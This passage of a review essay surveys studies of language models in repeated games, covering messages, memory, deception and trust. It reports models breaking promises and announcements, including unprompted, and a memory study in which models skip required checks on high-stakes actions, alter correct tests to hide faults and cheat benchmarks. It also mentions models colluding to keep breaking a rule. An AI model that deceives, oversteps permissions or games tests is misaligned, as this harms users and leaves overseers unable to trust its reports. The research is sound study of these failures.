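Removing it from one late layer of Qwen raised switching from 6% to 70%, not far below Qwen's 85% in that game without messages. The model had gone back to alternating rather than choosing at random, since it usually gave a very high probability to each move it made.

This is a striking result from a small change. However, the researchers did not remove a random direction from the same layer as a control, so they cannot rule out that any similar damage would bring the alternation back. The two sets of messages also suggest different moves, so the direction may represent which move to make rather than what a message means.

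### Recovering from a defection

Messages have a clearer use in helping players who are steadily defecting return to cooperation. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B play thirty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The software flipped 10% of all moves at random, so a player who saw a defection could not tell whether the opponent had meant it. Each player wrote a one-sentence message after choosing its move, and the opponent read it before the next round. Players could therefore use messages to explain their last move as well as announce their next one.

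The prompts gave each player one of three characters. Neutral players simply maximised their payoff, benevolent ones had instructions not to deceive or exploit anyone, and deceptive ones had instructions to mislead others for their own benefit. Each pairing of characters played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

After both players had defected, a neutral player returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. The difference is larger for the pair, because either player can return first. If the two decide independently, the probability that at least one returns is 1 − 0.91² = 0.17 without messages and 1 − 0.78² = 0.39 with them. The average wait for one of them to return then falls from about six rounds to under three.

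In the paper's example of a game without messages, one player defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated and forgave at different times, and by round 20 they were defecting permanently. In its example with messages, both players defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this time but added, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward". Both cooperated in round 18.

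Messages can support forgiveness only if they are informative. Neutral players broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, benevolent players broke none, and deceptive players broke 84%. Each player chose its move before writing its message, so the broken promises were already lies when they were written.

Deceivers did not do well in this game. Judging by the paper's payoff matrix, which seems to describe the games with messages, a deceiver earned 1.69 points a round against a neutral player, who earned 1.55. Two neutral players playing each other earned 2.33 each. With 10% of moves flipped, two players who always chose to cooperate would earn 2.89 each, and two who always chose to defect would earn 1.29, so even the neutral pairs fell well short of full cooperation.

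Tirapongprasert and colleagues also calculated which characters would spread in a large population if those with above-average payoffs became more common. Without messages, a population of deceivers could resist newcomers in 26% of the resampled versions of the data. With messages, deceivers died out, and a fully benevolent population was stable in 70% of the versions. However, the players labelled "benevolent" chose to cooperate only 28% of the time without messages and 33% with them, so honesty may have contributed more to their success than kindness.

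The researchers report that a simple classifier perfectly separated the promises a deceiver would break from those it would keep when given the model's hidden states, but did no better than chance when given its written reasoning. However, they took the hidden states just before the model stated its move. A state that precedes the word "Defect" should differ from one that precedes "Cooperate" whether or not the model has deceived anyone. The comparison is also very uneven, because only 25 of the 1,261 promises came from rounds in which the deceiver meant to cooperate.

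### When nobody can shut out the cheat

The same researchers gave the same model a game in which players can gain by deceit. Four players share an orchard beside polluted water. Each round, every player chooses either to harvest apples or to clean the water. The harvesters split the apples equally, and the cleaners get none. Pollution grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two players must clean to hold it steady. The crop shrinks when pollution is above 15 units and fails completely at 100.

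The table shows average payoffs per round when one player differed from the other three.

| Group | Lone player, silent | Lone player, messages | Each other player, silent | Each other player, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |

A lone deceiver among three benevolent players earned nearly twice as much when the players could exchange messages. The group also earned slightly more, 11.27 points a round instead of 10.18, but the deceiver's gain exceeded the group's, so the other three earned less. Deceivers said they were cleaning in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The benevolent players cleaned in 71% to 78% of rounds when they could talk, compared with about 62% when they couldn't. With three of them, that comes to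 a little over two cleaners a round, just enough to keep the crop healthy without the deceiver's help.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who catches a cheat can defect against that partner, which takes away the cheat's benefit from cooperation without hurting anyone else. In the orchard, cleaning helps all four players, and no one can limit the benefit to those who also clean. If the honest players stop cleaning, the crop fails for them too. They can reduce the cheat's share by harvesting alongside it, but that leaves fewer players to clean.

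The prompt listed every player's past moves by name, so the honest players could see that the deceiver kept harvesting, even if a few of those moves might have been accidents. Better detection would not have solved the problem, because they had no way to act on what they saw. Testing a rule that barred known cheats from harvesting would have shown whether messages are still dangerous once a group can exclude someone.

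When players could exchange messages, the payoff of a lone neutral player among benevolent ones fell from 4.03 to 1.50. It profited from free-riding in silence, but when it had to talk without instructions to deceive, it did more than its share of the work. Messages therefore helped the selfish player that lied, but not selfish players in general.

### Announcements that models plan to break

Those deceivers were told to lie. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models break their word without being told to. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each player privately wrote down what it planned to do and say, announced a move to the group, and then chose its real move after reading all the announcements. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

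GPT-5.2, Claude and Llama all broke their word, but how often depended heavily on the game. In groups of copies of one model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in one game and 15.3% in another. Claude's rates ranged from 0% to 61.9% and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. A researcher who tested honesty in only one game would therefore learn very little about the model.

Breaking an announcement can help the other players instead of betraying them. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish at the others' cost. Everyone earns 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT-5.2 players nearly always broke their announcements, ordering the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one, and earned 2.00. Llama players broke theirs just as often, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered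 the cheap one and earned 2.99.

Experience made some models more honest, but not in every game. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke more than 90% of its announcements throughout that game. In the public goods game, its rate fell from nearly 100% to 1% by the ninth round. In a game where one player must volunteer or all lose, its rate rose from 10% to more than 30%.

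Where models broke their word most, the private plan had already described more than 90% of the broken announcements. The planning prompt has the player state separately what it will do and what it will say, which comes close to suggesting that the two could differ. A related paper, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, removed any mention of strategy or deception and let GPT-5.4 players talk freely while gathering resources. It still classed 28.65% of messages as deceptive among players whose goals fully matched, more than among competitors. Prompts about strategy are evidently not the only cause of deceptive messages, but it is odd that players with nothing to gain from deceiving each other did it most.

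Talking carries another risk in groups that mix models. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama player among four GPT-5.2 players earned 0.82 points a round, while the others earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude players, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama relies on announcements, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The reported payoffs fit a rule under which a player who orders the cheap dish while the other four order the expensive one earns −1.8 points, and the others earn 3.2 each. If the others always ordered the expensive dish, Llama must have ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds among GPT-5.2 players and 52% among Claude players. It therefore partly protected itself by ordering the expensive dish in the remaining rounds. In groups of its own copies, Llama also ordered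 the cheap dish after hearing others announce expensive orders. A model that relied on announcements would be unlikely to do this.

Llama did even worse when it announced last, earning 0.23 among GPT-5.2 players. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama having more announcements to trust. But every player reads all five announcements before ordering, so announcing last gives Llama no extra information when it chooses its dish. Replacing the other players' announcements with false ones, without changing their actual orders, would test how much Llama relies on what the others announce.

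Claude and GPT-5.2 players did not exploit each other. Both ordered the expensive dish throughout and earned exactly 2.00. In the first round, they announced the cheap dish about 90% of the time, but by the fourth they were truthfully announcing the expensive one. Their trust ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5 as honest announcements made their orders predictable, but they still did not cooperate, so their scores did not improve.

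### Plain language and numbers

Messages can also raise cooperation in one model and lower it in another. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), Llama 4 Maverick generally cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma when players could send messages in English or Arabic, but less when they wrote in Vietnamese. GPT-4o cooperated slightly less with messages in all three languages.

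In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if players can send only numbers. They had GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large play the same four games that Lorè and colleagues used, for either one round or ten. The prompts described each player as cooperative or selfish. Depending on the condition, the players sent plain sentences, sent ten numbers as a message, produced ten random numbers on request, saw random numbers from the software, or had no messages.

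Plain-language messages had no consistent effect on cooperation compared with number messages. In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o player, 53% of moves were cooperative with plain language and 19% with numbers. For two selfish DeepSeek players, the figures were 18% and 96%. In a single-round game, two selfish Claude players cooperated 2% of the time with plain language and 53% with numbers. Selfish players may cooperate less with plain language because they can use it to state a selfish aim, which then stays in the prompt when they choose a move.

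Repetition did not reliably raise cooperation either. GPT-4o pairs with at least one selfish player generally cooperated less in the tenth round than in a single-round game. But these games are a poor test of whether repetition helps. The players knew that the tenth round was the last, and the study reports cooperation in that round, when no one can retaliate against a defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt also states that only the final round's penalty counts, so the earlier rounds carry no penalty and defecting in the last one is the best response.

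When GPT-4o had to send a message in ordinary decimal numbers, two values made up about 80% of the numbers it sent in the prisoner's dilemma and in Harmony. The numbers mostly came from the payoffs. In snowdrift, where mutual cooperation earns 3 and exploiting a cooperator earns 5, the most common exchange was a row of 3s from the cooperative player and a row of 5s from the selfish one. But in the stag hunt, the cooperative player followed the same exchange with cooperation in nine games and defection in nine others, so the numbers did not reliably predict what a player would do.

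Players did react to the numbers they received. In single-round games, a player's move depended significantly on the opponent's number message in 21 of the 60 combinations that Buscemi and colleagues could test. Random numbers from the software had a significant effect in none of 53 combinations. Numbers that a model produced as a "random" sequence had an effect about as often as deliberate messages, in 23 of 57 combinations, so the sender did not need to intend to communicate.

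Even random numbers could disturb a game, though. When the software inserted them into a single prisoner's dilemma, two cooperative Mistral players cooperated in 59% of moves, compared with 95% in the other conditions. Which numbers appeared made no detectable difference. Like the test with unrelated text, this is a reason to compare real messages with filler as well as with silence.

### When people talk to a model

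People gain a lot from talking to a model, at least when the model is already willing to cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 participants play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator 0. Under these rules, the threat of permanent punishment can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least (37 − 30) / (37 − 17) = 0.35, well below the actual 80%.

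| Partner and chat | Participants' own cooperation | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 84% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83.2% |
| Another person, chat before every round | about 77% | 69.0% |

One conversation before the game produced nearly all of the gain. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about 90% of games or more, with or without chat, so the conversation mainly changed what people did. The share of participants who played as if they had decided to defect throughout fell from about 40% without the conversation to almost none with it, which left little for further conversation to improve. When cooperation broke down, the human had defected first in 81.5% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the chat condition.

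The gain from chat is too large to be explained by the study's design, but differences in setup complicate some of the comparisons in the table. Participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 played at a laboratory in Lancaster, while the other two groups played in Birmingham. Participants also had 120 seconds to chat with the model before each round, but only 40 with another person. The longer conversations could partly explain GPT-5.2's eight-point advantage over a human partner, which was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

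People seemed to follow different strategies with human partners than with GPT-5.2. With chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, at 40%, while against GPT-5.2 it was unconditional cooperation, also at 40%. These estimates are uncertain because the two strategies make identical moves until someone defects, and only 16% of rounds against GPT-5.2 came after a defection in the same game.

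Players kept their promises much more reliably than they carried out their threats. When a player had promised to cooperate on some condition and the other met it, the first player cooperated in 94% to 98% of cases. When a player had threatened to punish a defection and the other then defected, the first player punished it only half the time. These counts include GPT-5.2's messages, although Anwar and Georgalos present the result as a fact about the human participants. The figure for threats comes from the games with chat before every round, where threats appeared in 1.6% of the participants' messages and nearly a third of all messages. That works out to about 14 threats from the participants and more than 500 from GPT-5.2, so the model did almost all of the bluffing.

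## What happens when a model has both conversation and memory?

In one experiment, language models usually reasoned at a lower level with both an adviser and a record of past rounds than with the record alone. But the timing of the conversation changed along with the memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether conversation affects how a model uses its record. Better evidence comes from a narrower test, in which the effect of an opponent's message depended on the opponent's last move, but nobody has yet run the full comparison of conversation and memory.

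### An adviser and a record together

In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested their six models with an adviser, with a record, and with both. They concluded that the reasoning level with both is between the levels with either one alone. The table shows the mean levels in the study's main fits.

| Model | Level-K: baseline | Level-K: chat | Level-K: record | Level-K: both | Poisson: baseline | Poisson: chat | Poisson: record | Poisson: both |
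|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 1.08 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.46 | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 1.07 | 0.68 |
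| Qwen-Max | 0.68 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1.23 | 0.63 |

In the Level-K fit, all six models with both chat and the record fall between their levels with chat alone and with the record alone. In the Poisson fit, DeepSeek and Gemini fall below both of those levels, and Llama is barely above its level with chat alone.

The study repeated both fits with one level fewer and with one level more, which makes 36 comparisons. The combined level lies between the other two in 26 of them, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are the only models for which this holds every time. In 35 of the 36 comparisons, models had a lower level with both an adviser and a record than with the record alone. This includes five of DeepSeek's six comparisons, even though an adviser without a record had raised DeepSeek's level.

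It is less clear whether having both is better than having neither. In the Level-K fit, DeepSeek's level is well above its baseline and GPT-4o mini's is slightly above, while the other four models' levels are below. In the Poisson fit, Qwen-Max's level is also above its baseline, and GPT-4o's is almost unchanged.

Averaged over all pairings in CHBench's tables, models earned 2.29 points a round with both conversation and memory, compared with 2.41 with conversation alone, 2.48 with memory alone and 2.15 with neither. Five of the six models, all except DeepSeek, earned less with both than with either one alone.

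The evidence against the adviser is stronger when the models already have a record. An adviser alone lowered most models' levels but raised their payoffs, which could mean that they simply cooperated more. When the models already had a record, adding an adviser lowered the average payoff of all six, and their levels fell too. Extra cooperation doesn't explain both drops well. Something about the advice or the longer prompt seems to have made the models play worse.

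### Why the timing matters

Conversation and memory interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. For the reasoning level, or any other measure, the size of the interaction is

interaction = (both − record) − (chat − neither).

The first bracket is the adviser's effect when the player has a record, and the second is its effect without one. If the effects of the adviser and the record simply add up, the result is zero.

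In the Level-K fit, the interaction between adviser and record is almost exactly zero for Gemini and Llama. An adviser lowered Gemini's level by 0.48 whether or not it had a record. GPT-4o's level fell by 0.50 without a record but only 0.20 with one, so the record seems to have limited the drop. An adviser raised DeepSeek's level by 0.29 without a record and lowered it by 0.38 with one. The pattern also depends on the fit, since in the Poisson fit Llama's level fell by 0.08 without a record and 0.39 with one.

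These figures would be hard to interpret even if they agreed, because the conversations took place at different times. In the chat condition, players talked to their advisers once, before round 1. In the combined condition, they talked only after rounds 10 and 20, so they played the first ten rounds with a record and no advice, and the last ten with twice as much advice as in the chat condition. Unlike the advisers in the chat condition, theirs could also read the record and discuss what the opponent had done.

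The ten rounds without advice could produce an in-between result by themselves. Suppose that a model plays those rounds at its record-alone level, and the other twenty at its chat-alone level. Its average would be roughly

(1/3) × record + (2/3) × chat.

For Qwen-Max this gives (1.15 + 2 × 0.27) / 3 = 0.56, the same value as the Level-K fit. Across all six models, the predicted average is 0.77 and the measured average is 0.82. The match is worse for some individual models, such as GPT-4o mini, with a predicted level of 0.54 and a measured level of 0.76. The results are compatible with an adviser wiping out the benefit of the record as soon as it speaks, but equally compatible with a milder effect that grows with each conversation.

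Fitting rounds 1 to 10 of the existing data separately from rounds 11 to 30 would show whether the level drops when the advice arrives. The level in the first ten rounds should be close to the level with the record alone, since the prompts are nearly the same.

CHBench also reports that models did better with a record of only ten rounds and no adviser than with a full record and an adviser. This held for all six models in the Level-K fit and five of the six in the Poisson fit. The paper presents this as evidence of memory's importance, but the combined condition had the longer record, so the result is better evidence that the advice hurt performance.

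The timing of conversation hardly affected people who played with GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos contrast this with an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people playing with each other cooperated more when they could keep talking.

GPT-5.2's own play differed with the timing of the chat. The model had a record of the current game in every condition, and the researchers estimated which standard strategies best described its moves. Without chat, tit-for-tat accounted for 90% of its play and GRIM, which never returns to cooperation after a defection, for 8%. With one chat before the game, the shares were 47% and 43%. With a chat before every round, they were 64% and 0%. Anwar and Georgalos advise against concluding that an early agreement makes the model strict and continued talk makes it lenient, because its partners behaved differently in each condition and its estimated strategy depends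 on the games it happened to play.

### The same message after different moves

Lorè and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling both the opponent's last move and its message. In a second replay of their finished games, they replaced the summary of the previous round with an invented one in which the model had cooperated and its partner had either cooperated or defected. They then added one of two standard messages from the partner, either a friendly one ("I intend to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome this round.") or a selfish one ("I intend to prioritize my own highest possible score this round.").

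Each decision has four versions, one for each combination of two possible moves and two possible messages. For each version, the researchers calculated the expected switching rate, as in their first replay. The table shows how many percentage points higher that rate was after the selfish message than after the friendly one.

| Model | Partner had cooperated | Partner had defected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.20 | −3.64 |
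| Falcon 3 7B | 39.79 | −0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.90 | −24.32 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 19.91 | −12.70 |

For Gemma and Granite, the effect of the message clearly reverses. The selfish message made Gemma's play less steady than the friendly one did after a cooperative move, but much steadier after a defection. Falcon reacted strongly to the message when its partner had cooperated and hardly at all when its partner had defected. Qwen's effects are small, and its interaction in snowdrift is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

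An experiment that ignored the partner's last move would miss most of the selfish message's effect on the two models. Averaged over both possible moves, the message lowers Gemma's expected switching by about 6 points and raises Granite's by about 4, which are much smaller changes than those seen when the last move is taken into account.

One explanation is that the models become undecided when a partner's words and actions conflict. A friendly message after a defection is hard to interpret, and so is a selfish one after cooperation. If a model cooperates with probability p in one round and q in the next, its expected switching rate splits into two parts:

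(p − q)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how far the model's preference shifts between rounds. The other two measure how undecided it is within each round, and are largest when p and q are one half. These two terms account for 19.84 of Falcon's 20.29 points of interaction, 12.66 of Gemma's 18.11 and 9.07 of Granite's 16.31. Lorè and colleagues get the totals by halving the difference between the two columns of the table. The two terms' shares fit the explanation, although Lorè and colleagues do not label any pair of move and message as a conflict.

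This is the cleanest evidence so far that the record affects how a model interprets a message. The effect appears within the first few rounds, so it doesn't depend on a long history. But the experiment measured steadiness rather than cooperation, and it varied what the last round contained, not whether the model had a record. The invented round sometimes contradicted the rest of the game, since most of these games contained few defections. Because the researchers replayed decisions from finished games, the models never faced the consequences of a changed move.

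Results from whole games suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Buscemi and colleagues found that in the snowdrift game, the form of communication made virtually no difference over a single round but a clear difference over ten. Players in the longer games could use earlier rounds to interpret messages. But they could also retaliate, and the study compares only their final moves, so the record of earlier rounds may not explain the difference.

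Tirapongprasert and colleagues showed that messages help players recover from an error. Their players always had the full record, so these games can show only what messages add to it, not how much messages would help without it.

### Notes and discussion in Avalon

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, gave models persistent memory as well as conversation. Copies of GPT-5.1 played 188 games of The Resistance: Avalon, a party game of hidden loyalties. With five players, three are good and two are evil. The evil players know each other, but Merlin is the only good player who knows who they are. The good players win if they complete three of five missions and the evil players then fail to guess which player is Merlin.

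For each mission, a leader proposes a team of two or three. Every player comments on the proposal in a sentence or two, and then they all vote on it. The members of an approved team each vote secretly for the mission to succeed or fail, and a single vote to fail sabotages it. Good players always vote for success, and evil players may do so too, to gain trust.

At the end of each game, all the players learned each other's roles. Each model then wrote an assessment of its own play and a short observation about each of the others. In later games, it received its last three self-assessments and all its observations. The roles changed at random from game to game, but the names stayed the same, so a model could use its notes to form an impression of "Alice" or "Bob" over several games.

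The games fall into four sets.

| Set | Games | Players | Notes from earlier games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 50 | 5 | Yes |
| Group size, with memory | 60 | 5 to 10 | Yes |
| Group size, without memory | 60 | 5 to 10 | No |
| Reasoning effort | 18 | 5 | Yes |

The players brought their notes into the conversation. In the 50 reputation games, Ellawela found 105 remarks that used earlier games to justify a position, such as a preference for a pair that "historically plays a bit more conservatively". Some players later used the discussion to argue against relying on the past. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had since become evil.

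The notes themselves are weaker evidence of insight. Players described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times when he was good and never when he was evil, but they wrote these descriptions after the game had revealed his role. The difference may show only that the models describe a player differently when they know he was evil.

The study's main result is that players with a good reputation joined more missions. Ellawela counted the positive words in each player's notes after 20 games and found 76 for Alice, 63 for Diana, 49 for Charlie, 42 for Bob and 29 for Eve. In the next 30 games, Alice and Diana together took 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve took. The difference was 38% without the places that leaders gave themselves.

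This is a correlation in a single group of five. All 30 games involve the same names and the same accumulated notes, so they are not 30 independent tests of whether reputation matters. With only two players on each side of the comparison, the better-regarded pair would come out ahead by luck half the time. The size of the gap makes luck less likely, but several other causes could explain it. Alice and Diana may have drawn good roles more often. GPT-5.1 may also favour certain names, or the name that comes first in its list of players, which would have helped Alice both before and after game 20. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar bias towards whichever move their prompts listed first.

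The ten five-player games where nobody had notes offer a partial check. If Alice and Diana also joined more teams in those games, reputation could not be the reason, but Ellawela does not report those counts. Swapping the notes on Alice and Eve before game 21 would be a more direct test. If reputation matters, Eve should then join more teams and Alice fewer.

What the study does report for the matched games is how often evil won. Each figure covers ten games.

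| Players | Evil wins, with notes | Evil wins, without notes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 50% | 60% |
| 7 | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 90% |
| 9 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 100% |

In total, evil won 40 of the 60 games with notes and 48 of the 60 without. This suggests that memory helped the good players, which would make sense because they have more to learn about the others than the evil players do. But a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if all the games were independent, and the games with notes are not, since a misleading note can affect every game after it. Half of the difference comes from the nine-player games.

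The last set of games varied how long the models reasoned before each decision. Evil players let early missions succeed in none of the six games at the low setting, five of six at medium and four of six at high. In the other five-player games, all at the low setting, they did so about 36% of the time, so zero in six was probably unusually low. More reasoning may well lead to more patient deception, but six games per setting are too few to establish that. The models had notes at all three settings, so these games don't show whether memory contributed.

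Every Avalon game included discussion, so the study can't measure an interaction between conversation and memory. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) has the same limitation. Its models play a donation game, where a player can give up some of their own payoff to give someone else a larger benefit, and they gossip about how others have behaved. When the researchers removed the models' reflections on earlier play but left the gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode and o4-mini still cooperated nearly all the time, while Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B fell to constant defection.

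The paper explains this by saying that models with weaker reasoning need the reflections. However, GPT-4o mini, which is not a strong reasoner, still cooperated more than 90% of the time without them. Gossip also gives a model a kind of memory, because the model can read old messages about a player. Taking away its reflections therefore removes only part of its information about the past.

### When a note outlives its conversation

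Notes can also carry what was said in a conversation into situations where it no longer applies. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested this with GPT-5.6 and five Claude models, including Claude Fable 5. Each model had a harmless session with a user, such as a routine file clean-up in which the user said there was no need to keep asking for confirmation. The researchers then gave the model a new task in a new session. The prompt included either the model's own note from the earlier session or the raw transcript.

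The new tasks were simulated but had much higher stakes. One example was making a large payment to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

Liang and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A model can write the note too broadly, turning permission for one clean-up into a rule never to ask. In their audit, 93% of the 599 permission notes were broader than what the user had said. A model can also read its memory too broadly, applying it to cases its wording doesn't cover. This second fault is visible with raw transcripts, because nobody has reworded them. Raw transcripts raised the rate of unchecked actions to between 10% and 60% for the same two models, so better notes would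 reduce the problem but not remove it.

The tone of the earlier conversation also affected the models' judgments. After users had asked for kindness in a difficult time, Sonnet 4.6's notes raised its preference for a user's weaker poem from 21% to 55%. After users had complained that feedback was too soft, Opus 4.7's notes led it to claim flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

In a third set of experiments, models first repaired outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right thing to do. Their notes later led them to change correct tests that had caught a real fault. Claude Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82% of cases with its own notes, 1% with transcripts and 3% without memory. The effect varied widely among current models. On a separate benchmark where passing the tests required cheating, notes of this kind raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable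 5's only from 18% to 19%.

Liang and colleagues designed their later tasks so that the memory was irrelevant, which means their experiments could reveal harm from memory but not its benefits. They did not test repeated games, where past play against the same opponent is usually relevant. The closest parallel to their setup is a player that meets a new opponent while holding notes on an old one. In tests of this kind with MemoPilot's trained notes, the old notes lowered scores in rock-paper-scissors but raised them in poker.

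The comparison with games also helps explain why a short note can be better than a transcript in one study and worse in another. Goodyear and colleagues' drivers played closer to equilibrium with summaries than with full transcripts, but they were repeating the same game. A note saves the reader work by replacing details with a conclusion, but the omitted details may be the ones that show when the conclusion holds. Suppose "open with a defection" is good advice against only one opponent in five. The advice does no harm against the other four if the note specifies the opponent and the model follows that limit, but without that detail, a model that follows the note will open wrongly against them.

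Memory can also preserve behaviour that two models have developed together. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that models working on a joint task kept up a shared habit of breaking a rule after the reward for it stopped, but lost the habit when their memory was erased.

### A test that would separate the effects

A clean experiment would test each kind of conversation on players with and without a record, keeping everything else the same. The table sets out one version.

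| What varies | Settings | What stays equal |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | None, with an adviser, with the opponent | Number, length and timing of the messages |
| Record | 0, 2 or 40 rounds | Length of the prompt |
| Ending | Announced in advance, or only a 99% chance of another round | Actual number of rounds |

Adviser chat and cheap talk with an opponent should be tested separately because they could affect how a player uses a record in different ways. An adviser can help the player interpret the record or distract the player from it. An opponent can make a promise that the record makes more or less believable. Conversations should take place before the first round and again at fixed points, whether or not the players have a record. An extra condition where the player sees the record but its adviser does not would show whether seeing the record improves the adviser's advice.

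To keep the prompts equally long, the software could replace missing rounds or messages with neutral text. This filler can itself affect play, as unrelated facts did in the replays by Lorè and colleagues, and its effects depend on whether the prompt presents it as a message from the partner. It therefore needs to be labeled as unrelated, and a few games without filler would show how much it matters.

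Liu and colleagues found in *The Memory Curse* that cooperation often rises when the record includes one past round, then falls as the record grows. Experiments therefore need to test more than two record lengths. Comparing only no record with a long one could show almost no effect of memory and miss both changes.

To decide when games end, the researchers could borrow a method from Anwar and Georgalos, who drew game lengths at random beforehand and used the same lengths in every session. With a 99% chance of another round, games would last 100 rounds on average. Half of the players would learn the length of their game at the start, and the others would know only the 99% chance. The games would then differ in what players knew about the ending but not in length. This matters especially for conversation because a promise to cooperate is worth less in a round that both players know is the last.

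Cooperation rates and payoffs would show the overall effects. The researchers should also measure how much a player's move depends on its opponent's previous one, with and without a conversation, to find out whether conversation changes how the player uses the record. Live games alone can't fully answer this, because a conversation that changes the first few moves also changes the record the player reads afterwards. Replaying saved records with different conversations would isolate the conversation's immediate effect.

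The number of games has to be large, because an interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference. It combines the results of four conditions. If cooperation rates vary between games with a standard deviation of s, and each condition has n games, the standard error of the interaction is

2s / √n.

If s is 30 percentage points and each condition has 100 games, the standard error of the interaction is 6 points, so only an interaction of about 12 points or more would stand out clearly. The table's 18 conditions would require 1,800 games and about 360,000 moves for one model in one type of game. *The Memory Curse* used only slightly more moves to cover seven models and four types of game. A first experiment could leave out the 40-round record, which would reduce the number of games by a third, but it would not test the effect of conversation in games with a long past.
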